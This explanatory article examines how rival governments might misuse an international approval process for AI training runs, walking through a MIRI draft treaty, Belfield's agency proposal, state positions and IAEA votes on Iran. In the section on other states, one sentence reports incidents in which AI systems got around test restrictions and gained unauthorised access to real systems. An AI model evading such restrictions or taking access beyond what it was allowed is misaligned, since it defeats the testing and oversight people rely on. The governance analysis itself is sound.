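# Fear that rivals would use an international AI approval process against a state

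## How an international body would approve a training run, and where a rival could interfere

An international approval process for artificial intelligence (AI) would bar anyone from starting a large training run until an international body or its inspectors approved it. A training run is the computation that produces or improves an AI model. No such process exists, but several researchers have proposed one because they expect that a sufficiently capable model could do grave harm before anyone had examined it. Governments have reason to be cautious about these proposals because their rivals would help run the approval body and could use it to slow or stop a competitor's AI programme on grounds that have little to do with safety. A rival's ability to interfere would depend on who reads the application, who must sign it, and what happens if nobody answers it.

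### Training runs and their size

Current AI models consist largely of parameters, numbers that determine how a model responds to an input. The largest models have hundreds of billions or more. Training adjusts the parameters little by little until the model performs well on many examples. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines a training run broadly, to include later fine-tuning as well as the first and usually largest computation. A developer who keeps improving one model might therefore have to apply for permission several times.

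Engineers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic steps it takes, called floating-point operations (FLOP). In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) puts OpenAI's GPT-2 at 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and the later GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. A frontier training run is one at or near the largest scale of its day.

FLOP stand in for the finished model's capabilities, which regulators would rather measure. The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, describes training compute as a useful proxy until better measures mature. Scher and colleagues would also prefer a limit based on capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict these before the run, whereas an engineer can estimate the FLOP in advance. A numerical limit leaves a hostile official little to dispute, but it mostly determines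 which runs need a closer look. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats it as an imperfect trigger for further scrutiny, and that scrutiny requires judgement.

### Notification, prior approval and checks afterwards

Prior approval is the strictest of three ways to oversee training. Under notification, a developer or its government announces a run and may start it regardless of how others respond. Scher and colleagues outline a possible six-stage sequence in which the United States and China exchange such notices at stage two and the full agreement takes effect at stage four. Checks after training usually determine whether the developer may release the finished model. Under prior approval, a developer may not start a run without permission. Belfield expects national rules to move in this direction. Developers would first give notice, then submit a risk assessment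 before each frontier run, and eventually need the kind of pre-approval that regulators already require for rocket launches and some high-risk biological experiments.

The safety argument for requiring approval before training is that a dangerous model is much harder to control once it exists. Governments would then have to police every use of it as well as any further training, and Scher and colleagues expect those controls to be more invasive. The political drawback is that a rival can stop the run for as long as it leaves the application unanswered, whereas ignoring a notification would not delay the run.

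### What states are afraid of

Much of the evidence on how international bodies behave when their members are at odds comes from two existing organisations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes civil nuclear energy and sends inspectors to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Its 35-state Board of Governors can refer a case to the UN Security Council but cannot impose penalties itself (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024, *Governing dual-use technologies*). The World Trade Organization (WTO), which governments created through the Marrakesh agreement of 1994, oversees trade rules and the settlement of disputes among its members. Appeals go to its Appellate Body, whose members take office only if no WTO government formally objects. Neither organisation approves AI projects or anything much like them, so they are better evidence of how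 states use votes and vetoes than of how the technical work would be done.

A decision is politicized if it depends on who the applicant is rather than on the criteria the body exists to apply. In principle, the test is whether the same application would have received the same answer if another country had submitted it. The test is hard to apply in practice because no two applications are alike and a government that wants to refuse one can usually find a technical reason.

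Honest disagreement can look much like political interference from outside. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a council of experts that would decide when limits on AI could safely be loosened. Finke writes that a government might reject the council's judgement in good faith because the two weigh risks differently, for example mass unemployment against loss of control over AI systems, or because one is more cautious than the other. Finke expects states to see even this kind of disagreement as a limit on their sovereignty, and to be less willing to join. A state's complaint that a refusal was political is therefore weak evidence that it was.

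A state may fear three kinds of interference. A hostile coalition could repeatedly outvote it in a body that decides by majority. A single state could block an application alone if the rules give it a veto. Or a rival could delay the application without rejecting it, either by placing a hold, an objection that suspends the file, or by asking more questions while the developer's chips sit idle. Protecting against one kind of interference can make another worse, since majority voting removes a lone opponent's veto but lets a coalition decide.

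### The most detailed draft

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation that wants governments to halt the development of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. Their draft agreement of November 2025 has fifteen articles with commentary. It is useful here because Articles III and IV specify who signs what, in enough detail to follow an application through the approval process. They offer the text as "an illustrative example", call its numbers guesses, and state that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

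An Executive Council and a secretariat, the Coalition Technical Body, would run the agreement. The Council would at first include only the United States and China, though it could admit others. The Technical Body would work under the Council, with a permanent staff led by a Director-General. It would track chips, review training plans and propose changes to the technical rules. The Council would make every positive decision by consensus, and any Council member could also veto the Technical Body's decisions.

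Under the draft, training runs below 10²² FLOP (the Monitored Threshold) need no approval. Runs above 10²⁴ FLOP (the Strict Threshold) are illegal, apart from special exceptions. Only runs between the two thresholds go through the approval process. The ban starts lower, at 10²³ FLOP, for further training of models that already existed when the agreement took effect.

These limits are far below the compute used to train frontier models. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 took twenty times the Strict Threshold, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025. The draft forbids frontier training runs and its approvals cover smaller ones, so it does not show how an international body would approve a frontier run. A rival would do less damage by blocking one of these smaller runs than by blocking a frontier run, but the same procedure applied to larger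 runs would give rivals the same opportunities to interfere, with far more at stake.

The table sets out the points at which a rival could act, in roughly the order in which an applicant would meet them.

| Step in the draft | Who decides | What a rival could do |
|---|---|---|
| Setting limits and permitted techniques | Technical Body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Tighten the criteria, or block an update |
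| Advance report | Technical Body | Demand more information; learn secrets from the file |
| Signatures at the site | One US and one Chinese inspector | Withhold a signature, or require changes |
| Monitoring and pauses | Technical Body, subject to a US or Chinese veto | Dispute the technical finding |
| Budget and appointments | United States and China, by consensus | Starve the body of money or staff |

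### One application, step by step

Suppose a laboratory in China wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10²³ FLOP, and officials in Washington would like it to fail. The example would work equally well with the countries reversed.

The laboratory may use only methods on the AI Technique Whitelist, the Technical Body's list of permitted training techniques. If the laboratory's plan depends on a new method, the Technical Body must first add it to the list, and the United States can veto the addition. Wasil and colleagues report that critics have accused Russia of using a similar power in the Wassenaar Arrangement, in which states coordinate their export controls on arms and on technology with military uses. The Arrangement decides by consensus, and the critics say Russia alone blocked updates to the control lists.

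Removing a technique from the list would be harder, because China could veto the removal. The rules therefore favour techniques already on the list and most disadvantage the laboratory with the newest methods. The only quick way to tighten the limits is through the Director-General, who can immediately change the FLOP thresholds or the boundaries of restricted research if inaction would pose a security risk. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. To exploit this power, a rival would need a sympathetic Director-General, whose appointment requires both governments' agreement.

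Restricted research is the least clearly defined of these criteria. The draft restricts, among other things, work that would "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance", and leaves a division of the Technical Body to interpret and revise the categories. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) covers how inspectors could enforce such limits but takes no position on where to set them. Until someone sets them, a rival can argue that an ordinary improvement breaches them.

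The Technical Body may also exempt certain work, such as medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety evaluations. An exemption can create a presumption of approval for runs in the monitored band, and can even permit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The Chinese laboratory would be an obvious candidate for an exemption, but the United States could veto it. If exemptions became the only lawful way to train a large model, this veto might matter more than any other power in the draft.

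Before the training run, China must report it to the Technical Body and submit all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total FLOP. Staff examine the data under supervision, and a log records their access. They may also request "any additional documentation relating to the training run". The draft doesn't limit how many requests they may make or how long the requests may take. Staff may deny the run if they judge their access to the data insufficient.

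A reviewer with honest doubts would want broad powers of this kind, since a dangerous method could be hidden anywhere in a large code base, but so would a reviewer who wanted to waste time. An American official could not order a request, because the requests come from international staff. The United States could still pass its suspicions to the Technical Body as intelligence, which the draft encourages, or its own inspector could decline to sign until the answers arrived.

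The file itself would be valuable to a rival. The Technical Body must share information about declared runs with the United States and China, and under Article X it "does not filter or withhold information" from either of them. This is meant to let each government verify compliance independently, because neither would trust an international staff to do it alone. American analysts could therefore study the code and data of a Chinese laboratory. However, inspectors may not carry storage devices or data out of the facility, staff must guard against duplication, and no state gains access to another's trained models without the owner's consent. These rules protect the model better than the ideas behind it, since an inspector who has read the code can remember how a method works. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of their plan.

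Inspectors representing the United States and China must be present at the training facility and approve the run in writing before it starts. Either side may withhold approval or require changes. This step gives a rival more room to interfere than any other in the draft. The inspectors' one stated task is to verify that the code uses only permitted techniques, but the draft does not limit refusals to runs that fail this check. An American inspector could confirm that every technique is permitted and still refuse to sign without breaking any rule. The inspector has no deadline, no duty to give reasons and no superior to whom the laboratory could appeal.

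No one could overrule the inspector's refusal. The Council can veto only decisions of the Technical Body, and the inspector acts for a government, not for that body. A Council decision to let the run proceed would need consensus, including the agreement of the government whose inspector refused.

Washington could also block the run without refusing approval. If the American inspector's visit kept being postponed for travel or staffing reasons, the run could not begin. Arms control offers a precedent. According to Wasil and colleagues, the United States reported in January 2023 that Russia had refused to reschedule inspections under New START, a treaty limiting nuclear weapons, after a pause during the COVID-19 pandemic. Russia had also failed to meet in the treaty's joint commission since October 2021. The missed inspections made it harder for the United States to check Russian forces but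 did not stop any American activity, whereas a missed visit under the draft AI agreement would stop the applicant's work.

The delay could easily last longer than the training run. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, the Nvidia chips the draft uses as its benchmark, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP. At that rate, 1,000 of them would finish the Chinese laboratory's run in about six days. A two-month wait for a signature would be ten times as long as the run. How much harm the delay does depends on how fast competitors are moving.

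Once the run has begun, the Technical Body may monitor it and ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the partly trained model. If it finds "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", it can order a pause until it considers the run safe. The order may cover a whole class of runs, so one finding could stop runs at several laboratories. The draft does not define what counts as worrisome. Specialists can interpret the same test result differently, so a rival could argue for the more alarming interpretation or dispute a finding that the danger had passed.

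Here the veto helps an applicant that sits on the Council. China could veto a pause in its own run even if the danger were real, which is a serious weakness in an agreement meant to prevent catastrophe. If China let the pause stand, however, the United States could veto the decision to resume. For these two governments, the greater risk of obstruction comes before a run starts, when inaction is enough to keep the chips idle. A laboratory in France or India would not have the protection of a veto. Both inspectors would have to sign for its run, and its government would have no seat on the Council unless the members admitted it.

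**Money and staff.** The Council's members fund its budget, which they adopt by consensus. They also appoint the Director-General by consensus, for four years. The draft has no rule for extending an old budget or naming an acting head if they fail to agree. A government could therefore slow every application, without objecting to any particular one, by blocking the budget or rejecting each candidate for Director-General. This would delay its own laboratories too, so the tactic suits a state that does little AI training or would gain from a general standstill.

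### Complaint, defiance and exit

A government that thought a refusal was political could complain under Article XI. The accused government would have to acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that didn't resolve the complaint, the case would go to the Executive Council, where the accused government can block any positive decision. Scher and colleagues took the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows ten days for an answer, and set shorter deadlines because AI develops quickly. They set no deadline for the inspector, however, so a state asked for a signature may take as long as it likes.

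Going ahead without permission would be dangerous. Under Article II, the parties assume that unauthorized AI development that exceeds the Article IV limits is aimed at superintelligence. Article XII permits them to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, with cyber or military attacks on the facilities. A state that wants to leave must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, give up its larger clusters of AI chips or make them inoperable. Finke, who envisions a looser agreement, recommends four months' notice, so that members could stay ahead of an outsider that had started building a large data centre. The harder it is to defy the body or leave it, the more a state has to fear from a rival's veto, but an agreement that members could ignore whenever they disliked a decision would do little for safety.

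The main restraint on the two leading powers is the prospect of retaliation. If the United States withholds a signature, China can withhold one in return. This would probably discourage casual obstruction as long as both had training runs they cared about. It would work poorly if one side had many more runs waiting than the other, and it doesn't protect countries without inspectors, because they have no signatures to withhold.

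### How another design moves the danger

The voting rule affects how easily a rival could interfere. In an earlier draft from the same institute, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the council has five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected states. It takes most decisions by majority, so no single government could stop a run by withholding a signature, but a coalition could outvote any government, including the United States or China. The notes acknowledge that states might not trust the organisation to act independently of its most powerful members.

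That draft is more favorable to the applicant on delay and secrecy. If the agency has not responded after 30 days, the run counts as approved, a rule known as deemed approval. This protection is weak because the agency can extend the period as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time, though a state may appeal against excessive delay to the agency's head or its council. The agency also keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation. In the later version, Scher and colleagues dropped both rules and gave the United States and China a far larger role in verification. That version removes the threat of a hostile majority for those two governments, but in exchange it lets each of them veto the other's runs and see the other's files.

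### Belfield's alternative: approve the regulator, not the run

Belfield's design would involve foreign governments less in individual training runs. National regulators would assess the risks of frontier training in their own countries and might in time approve each run. An International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, would write common standards, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would press states to comply by refusing to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to any state whose regulatory system the agency had not certified.

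The division of labour is somewhat blurred. The agency Belfield proposes would monitor firms and data centres and might inspect them itself, while an earlier proposal by Trager and colleagues describes a body that would certify whole jurisdictions. Belfield calls the difference a matter of degree. Still, an American official could not stop a single Chinese run by withholding a signature, because a Chinese regulator would make the decision. Routine applications would also reveal less. Belfield suggests remote checks that could confirm how chips are being used without revealing the content of the computation.

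A rival would target the certificate instead. It could press for standards that the other country's regulator would struggle to meet, question the monitors' findings, or keep asking for evidence until the certificate lapsed. Chances to interfere would come less often than under a system that examines every run, but each would matter more, since losing the certificate would cut off a country's whole industry from new chips. Belfield notes that chips are hard to stockpile because each generation soon goes out of date. A country with no advanced chip industry of its own would feel the loss within a few years at most. He accepts that the scheme could look like an unfair division between those allowed to have a dangerous technology and those who are not, a complaint states have long made about the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

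Belfield also thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. He cites general antagonism between the two countries, Chinese objections to American export controls on chips, and Western worries about espionage. China would then have no vote on the standards and could not contest a finding as a member, while the members would decide whether it could buy their chips.

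## What governments have said about international control of AI

Researchers proposed both Belfield's allied agency and the draft agreement with its American and Chinese inspectors. No government has yet had to decide whether to accept an approval process for training runs, so governments' public statements are about international control of AI in general. Governments that resist such control give three main reasons, and often combine them.

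A government may object to an international AI approval process for three reasons. It may not want any foreigners to have a say in its technology policy, however fairly they behave. It may worry that international rules could slow it down in the middle of a competition, even if officials applied them honestly. Or it may fear that a hostile government would turn the rules, or the body that applies them, against it. Better procedures can make such misuse harder, but they do nothing for a government that rejects all outside authority and little for one that expects even a fair body to delay it.

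### The United States

The United States has rejected global AI governance more openly than any other government. On 25 June 2026, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau spoke in Washington at the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on technology supply chains. IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that he said "we must dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the United Nations and in the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed. He argued that American companies had built the most advanced AI and that no "state-directed rival" could keep pace with free-market countries that worked together. Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg told the same audience that governments should see AI as an opportunity and not mainly as something to restrict.

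The reasons Landau and Helberg gave were free markets and private enterprise. Landau named a Chinese-led organisation among the venues he rejected, but he did not cite fear of China as a reason. Their stated reasons are closest to a concern about losing national control, although they would also count against a strict domestic regulator.

The administration took the same position with the G20, the group of large economies, which the United States chaired in 2026. On 1 September a White House official said that the United States would ask members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, calls this argument procedural, because Washington offered no rules of its own and asked only that nobody create an institution that could write them. The G20 cannot compel its members, but Stan notes that national regulators cite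 the language it agrees on. At the Paris AI summit in 2025, Vice President JD Vance had already warned against paralysing the technology with regulation, and the United States had declined to sign the international statement.

On 23 September 2026 the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios warned there that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). That week President Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) points out in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that this position set him apart even from the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

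Trump has also made the argument about speed. On 19 November he told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", short for "super intelligence", his administration's preferred term for AI. He accepted in the same remarks that AI had some bad elements that needed careful management. Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026) adds that he has repeatedly warned that global governance could hold the US back in its race with China.

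This argument is incomplete, because a rule that slowed both countries equally would still leave the leader ahead. International governance would cause the United States to lose its lead only if China evaded the rules, the rules restricted the leader more, or Chinese officials steered the body that applied them. Only the last is misuse by a rival, and Trump did not say in Shenzhen which he meant.

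The clearest American complaint about a rival's conduct in international bodies is in *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025. Its section on countering Chinese influence in such bodies objects that Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. This complaint is about the content of standards, not about Chinese officials delaying an American training run. That more specific fear appears mostly in the work of analysts, who attribute it to Washington. Scher and colleagues, for instance, proposed giving each government its own inspectors because they expected neither to trust an international staff.

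American conduct does not show whether the United States objects to blocked training runs in particular or to outside authority in general. In February 2026 the UN General Assembly approved the members of a 40-person scientific panel on AI, which assesses evidence and has no power over any laboratory. AP (2026) reported that only the United States and Paraguay voted no. A government worried mainly about blocked training runs would have little to fear from such a panel, so the vote suggests a general dislike of outside authority. But Kratsios's word "drift" suggests that officials may expect advisory bodies to grow into regulators, which would give them a reason to oppose such bodies early, whatever harm they fear from a regulator.

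The United States is willing to deal with China directly. The Center on International Cooperation describes a narrow agreement between the two countries on AI incidents, reached around the time of the September meetings. No third country has a vote in such an arrangement. A government might prefer this because it fears being outvoted, or equally because it expects to get better terms by bargaining alone.

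### China

China's public position is nearly the opposite of the United States'. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) says Beijing does not oppose international oversight of AI within a UN framework. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that China called for shared global governance at the Security Council meeting where the United States rejected international controls.

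China gives up little for now by supporting a UN framework. It has a permanent veto in the Security Council and often votes with the majority in the General Assembly, so it would have more protection at the UN than in a group organised by Washington. A general call for shared governance also does not commit China to letting foreign inspectors decide whether a Chinese laboratory may train a model. American officials have said what they would refuse, but it is much less clear how China would respond to an approval process with real power over its companies.

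China has been more definite about being shut out. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the government opposed "exclusive groups" that obstruct other countries' development of AI. It also objected to the use of technological monopolies and unilateral coercion to create barriers in the AI supply chain, which was widely understood to mean American controls on chip exports. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang warned in Shanghai that AI could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies, and proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed up to it in July 2026, a month after Landau dismissed it.

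In these statements, the Chinese government itself alleges misuse by rivals. It complains that a group it does not belong to will deny it chips, markets and influence over the rules. It has not said that a body it had joined would refuse its applications for political reasons, which is the misuse an approval body would make possible. Reforming how such a body votes would therefore address only part of China's concern, most of which is about who gets in and what happens to those left outside.

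Washington can make a similar complaint about the new organisation. Landau said that more than 20 countries supported the American initiative on AI opportunity, not far short of the 29 that signed up to the Chinese-led one. Each of the two leading AI powers has gathered a group of states around its own approach, and neither has reason to let the other's group judge its training runs.

### Company proposals for a coalition without China

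American AI companies have given Beijing more specific grounds for suspicion. In a July 2024 *Washington Post* article, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a US-led coalition of like-minded countries to keep authoritarian governments from shaping AI. His proposals included rules on exporting chips and models, and he mentioned an IAEA for AI as one possible way to set norms. He also wrote that the United States would need to keep talking to China.

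Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, went further in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* that October, suggesting that a coalition of democracies seek a clear lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain, scaling up quickly, and blocking or delaying adversaries' access to chips and the equipment to make them. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy. Amodei hoped that even the coalition's worst adversaries would eventually prefer that bargain to further competition.

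Chinese officials reading this would see a plan in which delaying China is one of the stated aims. If such a coalition later opened an approval body and invited China to apply, its founding members would already have written the standards and hired the staff, and they would control most of the advanced chips. An honest refusal on safety grounds would then look much like the earlier policy of delay, and China could quote the coalition's own documents. Belfield's agency of American allies would have the same problem.

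The proposals are weaker evidence of what the United States government intends. Altman and Amodei run companies that sell AI and would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors. The current administration has also shown no interest in the safety institution that a coalition might build. Pax Silica shares the proposals' emphasis on trusted partners and supply chains, but Helberg presented it as a way to speed up AI.

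### Other states

Most other governments have no frontier training runs for a rival to block. Some want more international control, and those wary of it mostly fear that the countries already ahead will keep the technology to themselves.

On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched the strongest recent appeal for a new institution, jointly with leaders or ministers from 20 countries and the president of the European Commission. The countries included Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, but not the United States or China. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day. The leaders were responding to recent incidents in which AI systems had got around test restrictions and gained unauthorised access to real systems.

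The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes modest requests. It asks companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. It asks governments to develop common standards and share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI reaches certain capability thresholds.

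The signatories do not mention approval, licences or training runs. The testing they describe would take place before deployment, when the model has already been trained, and their thresholds would trigger a meeting of governments, not a decision on an application. A rival could still delay or weaken the institution's standards, but it could not block a training run by withholding approval. A government that refused even this proposal for fear of a blocked run would be assuming, as Kratsios does, that the institution would become something stronger.

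Two days later Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council that his country took calls to pace frontier AI seriously, but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) explains that he was concerned that a small number of countries or companies would use a slowdown to control access to the technology. Pakistan was open to slowing down, and Dar directed his concern at whoever leads in AI. He did not single out India, Pakistan's main rival, or describe a procedure that India might exploit.

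Jahangir and Hendrix also collected statements from other leaders that month. India's external affairs minister, S. Jaishankar, defended each nation's right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own priorities, which clearly expresses concern about national control. President Javier Milei of Argentina objected that government control over innovation gives some people "the power to limit what everyone else can create". His objection applies to domestic regulators as much as foreign ones. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, refused to surrender his country's technological future "to paranoia", which is closer to the argument about speed.

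Other governments with similar worries wanted every state to take part in making the rules. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that because AI would affect every state, every state should have had the chance to shape the rules. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Türkiye called for a UN convention. Countries like these see universal membership as a way to prevent a few powers from acting as gatekeepers, while the United States sees it as making a hostile majority possible.

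### Two votes at the United Nations

UN members have held at least two votes on AI in 2026 that bear on the fear of misuse. Unlike statements, these votes show how governments act when a rival's name or text is before them.

Ukraine abstained in the February vote on the scientific panel because one of the 40 experts was a Russian, Andrei Neznamov, who works on the regulation and ethics of AI, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). The objection is easy to understand given Russia's invasion, and it shows how quickly nationality becomes an issue even in a body that only gives advice. An approval body would need staff to read other countries' applications, and some of those staff would come from rival states.

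The larger dispute came in late November in the General Assembly's Second Committee, where all 193 UN members can vote on economic and financial questions. Russia introduced a draft resolution on AI governance, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which cites the UN's press release. Russian reports, including Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), give the same numbers for and against but 42 abstentions. The full General Assembly was due to take up the text in December.

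The draft concerns two existing UN efforts, the scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Russia's deputy permanent representative, Dmitry Chumakov, presented the draft as a way for governments to review the first year of both and confirm their support. According to RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026), it affirms a central coordinating role for the UN and calls for technology transfer and stronger "digital sovereignty". Kommersant reports that it leaves out military uses and has a clause on protecting human rights throughout the life cycle of AI systems.

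Several delegations explained their positions, which EconoTimes summarises:

| State or group | Position | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | For | The text creates no duplicate processes |
| Mexico | For | Supportive, but the panel and dialogue must keep to their mandates |
| United States | Against | The text favours particular technologies and approaches |
| United Kingdom | Against | The vote itself showed a lack of consensus |
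| European Union | Against | The text departs from an earlier commitment and tries to influence a separate UN digital process in advance |
| Canada, Australia, New Zealand | Against | Mainly procedural objections |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funding for poorer countries to take part properly in the next dialogue |

Japan, Norway, Switzerland and Paraguay also voted against. Cuba argued that developing countries needed a meaningful role in building AI and setting its rules. The press accounts do not include China's vote.

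The American complaint about favoured technologies probably refers in part to open-source AI. RAPSI reports that during the negotiations other states had accused Russia of paying too much attention to open-source technology, setting up parallel negotiations, and quoting selectively from the Global Dialogue chairs' summary. Chumakov said that Russia had removed the most contentious passages and had not tried to split the consensus on AI. He said the opponents disliked the priority given to developing countries and the concern about a few companies and states holding most of the technology. Kommersant reports that he also accused Western governments of trying to postpone important decisions.

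An American official who distrusts international control could cite the vote as evidence. A geopolitical rival wrote a text on AI governance, and a majority approved it over the objections of the United States and most of its closest allies. The 79 supporters were only about 41 per cent of the UN's membership, but that was enough because the committee does not count abstentions when it determines a majority. The text passed despite arguments that it broke an earlier commitment or prejudged another process. If a body with the same membership and voting rule decided on training runs, a coalition of this size could refuse an American application.

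General Assembly resolutions on such subjects are recommendations, so this one binds nobody and gives no one power over a laboratory, a chip or a training run. Governments can therefore vote for it to please a partner or to register a general complaint about the concentration of technology, at almost no risk to themselves. They might behave differently if a vote could lose them access to American chips or set a precedent against their own laboratories. The draft would also have failed if adoption had required two-thirds of those voting yes or no, because it would have needed 91 votes and was twelve short.

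The 79 also did not vote to single out any country. The committee was not judging an application against agreed criteria, so the vote is not an example of a politicized decision. It shows that the United States can lose a vote on AI, which is a necessary part of what Washington might fear but far from all of it.

Two other votes on the committee's agenda are more relevant. In one, members rejected, by 110 votes to 50, an amendment to a trade resolution that, according to Ireland, contained language aimed at the EU's carbon border charge, which puts a price on the emissions behind certain imports. This attempt to use a general text against one bloc's policy failed clearly, in the same kind of forum and under the same majority rule. In the other, 179 states supported a resolution on sand and dust storms and three opposed it. The United States withheld its support, explaining that the resolution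 mentioned meetings that Iran had held in its capital. The American objection concerned the host government rather than sand and dust storms, and a state with an application before an approval body would have cause to fear similar reasoning.

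## A majority voting against one state: the IAEA Board and Iran

The IAEA's Board of Governors votes on whether a named country has broken its obligations, whereas the recent UN votes on AI concerned general texts. Since 2005 the Board has repeatedly voted that Iran has broken its obligations. Iran, with Russian and Chinese support in recent years, says Western governments use the Board as a weapon. The dispute is probably the closest existing example of what a government might fear from an AI approval body that decides by majority.

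### Who sits on the Board

The IAEA's Board has 35 seats. Under the Statute, the agency's founding treaty, the outgoing Board fills 13 of them each year by designating the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology and the leading state of any world region that the ten leave out. These designated states, which include the United States, Russia and China, can return every year. The General Conference, in which every IAEA member has a vote, elects the other 22 by region. Elected states serve for two years and cannot stand again immediately.

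Governments were arguing about this arrangement before the agency opened. *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (Mayhew, 2026) traces the dispute through the IAEA's archives. In 1956 India warned that a few industrially advanced countries would probably dominate the Board and produce "a colonial situation". In 1961 the Soviet Union complained of an "automatic voting majority" of Western powers and their allies, and argued for dividing the seats equally among socialist, capitalist and neutral countries. A few years later, even the United States acknowledged that the designated seats were permanent in practice.

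The Soviet Union's proposals did lose badly. In 1970, 20 Board members supported a Western-backed plan to enlarge the Board, while only Czechoslovakia, Hungary and the Soviet Union spoke for the Soviet alternative. Most states may simply have preferred the Western-backed plan, which the General Conference approved by 54 votes to nine, so the result doesn't prove that there was an automatic majority. Once states have agreed on who sits on such a body, though, its membership is hard to change. A 1999 amendment that would enlarge the Board to 43 seats has still not taken effect, because two-thirds of IAEA members must first accept it.

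### From an inspector's report to a vote

Inspectors, rather than the Board, carry out investigations. They report non-compliance to the Director General, who heads the secretariat and passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees that a state has failed to comply, the Statute requires it to call for a remedy and to report the case to all IAEA members, the UN Security Council and the General Assembly. The Statute sets no deadline for that report, so the majority can choose when to make it. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025 and sent the case to the Security Council in September 2026.

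IAEA staff may not take instructions from any government or disclose confidential information they learn at work, and member states promise not to try to influence them. However, the Director General works under the control of the Board, which appoints him by a two-thirds majority of votes cast. A Board majority can also order the secretariat to report on a particular question. The secretariat is therefore better protected from a single government than from a large and lasting majority.

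Under the IAEA's *Rules and Procedures of the Board of Governors*, most other decisions need only a simple majority of governors "present and voting". Governors who abstain count as not voting, so a proposal passes only if the yes votes outnumber the no votes. At least 24 governors must be present for the meeting to proceed.

In June 2025, 19 governors voted for the finding against Iran, three voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. If all 35 had voted yes or no, the sponsors would have needed 18 votes. Because only 22 did, they needed 12, seven fewer than they received.

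The abstentions made the vote easier to win but did not decide it. Had all 11 abstainers voted no, the finding would still have passed by 19 to 14, or by 19 to 16 if the two absentees had also voted no. In a similar case in June 2011, the Board found Syria in non-compliance by 17 votes to six, with 11 abstentions. If all those abstainers had voted no, the vote would have tied at 17 and the finding would have failed.

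### The votes on Iran

Britain, France and Germany, known together as the E3, have sponsored every resolution in the table, often with the United States.

| Date | For–against–abstaining | Sponsors | Opponents | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept 2005 | 22–1–12 | E3 | Venezuela | Finding of non-compliance |
| Feb 2006 | 27–3–5 | E3 | Cuba, Syria, Venezuela | Referral to the Security Council |
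| June 2020 | 25–2–7 | E3 | China, Russia | Call for full cooperation |
| June 2022 | 30–2–3 | E3, US | China, Russia | Call for urgent cooperation |
| Nov 2022 | 26–2–5 | E3, US | China, Russia | Specific actions demanded without delay |
| June 2024 | 20–2–12 | E3 | China, Russia | Warning that a full assessment might follow |
| Nov 2024 | 19–3–12 | E3, US | Burkina Faso, China, Russia | Full assessment ordered |
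| June 2025 | 19–3–11 | E3, US | Burkina Faso, China, Russia | Finding of non-compliance |
| Nov 2025 | 19–3–12 | E3, US | China, Niger, Russia | Demand for access and information |
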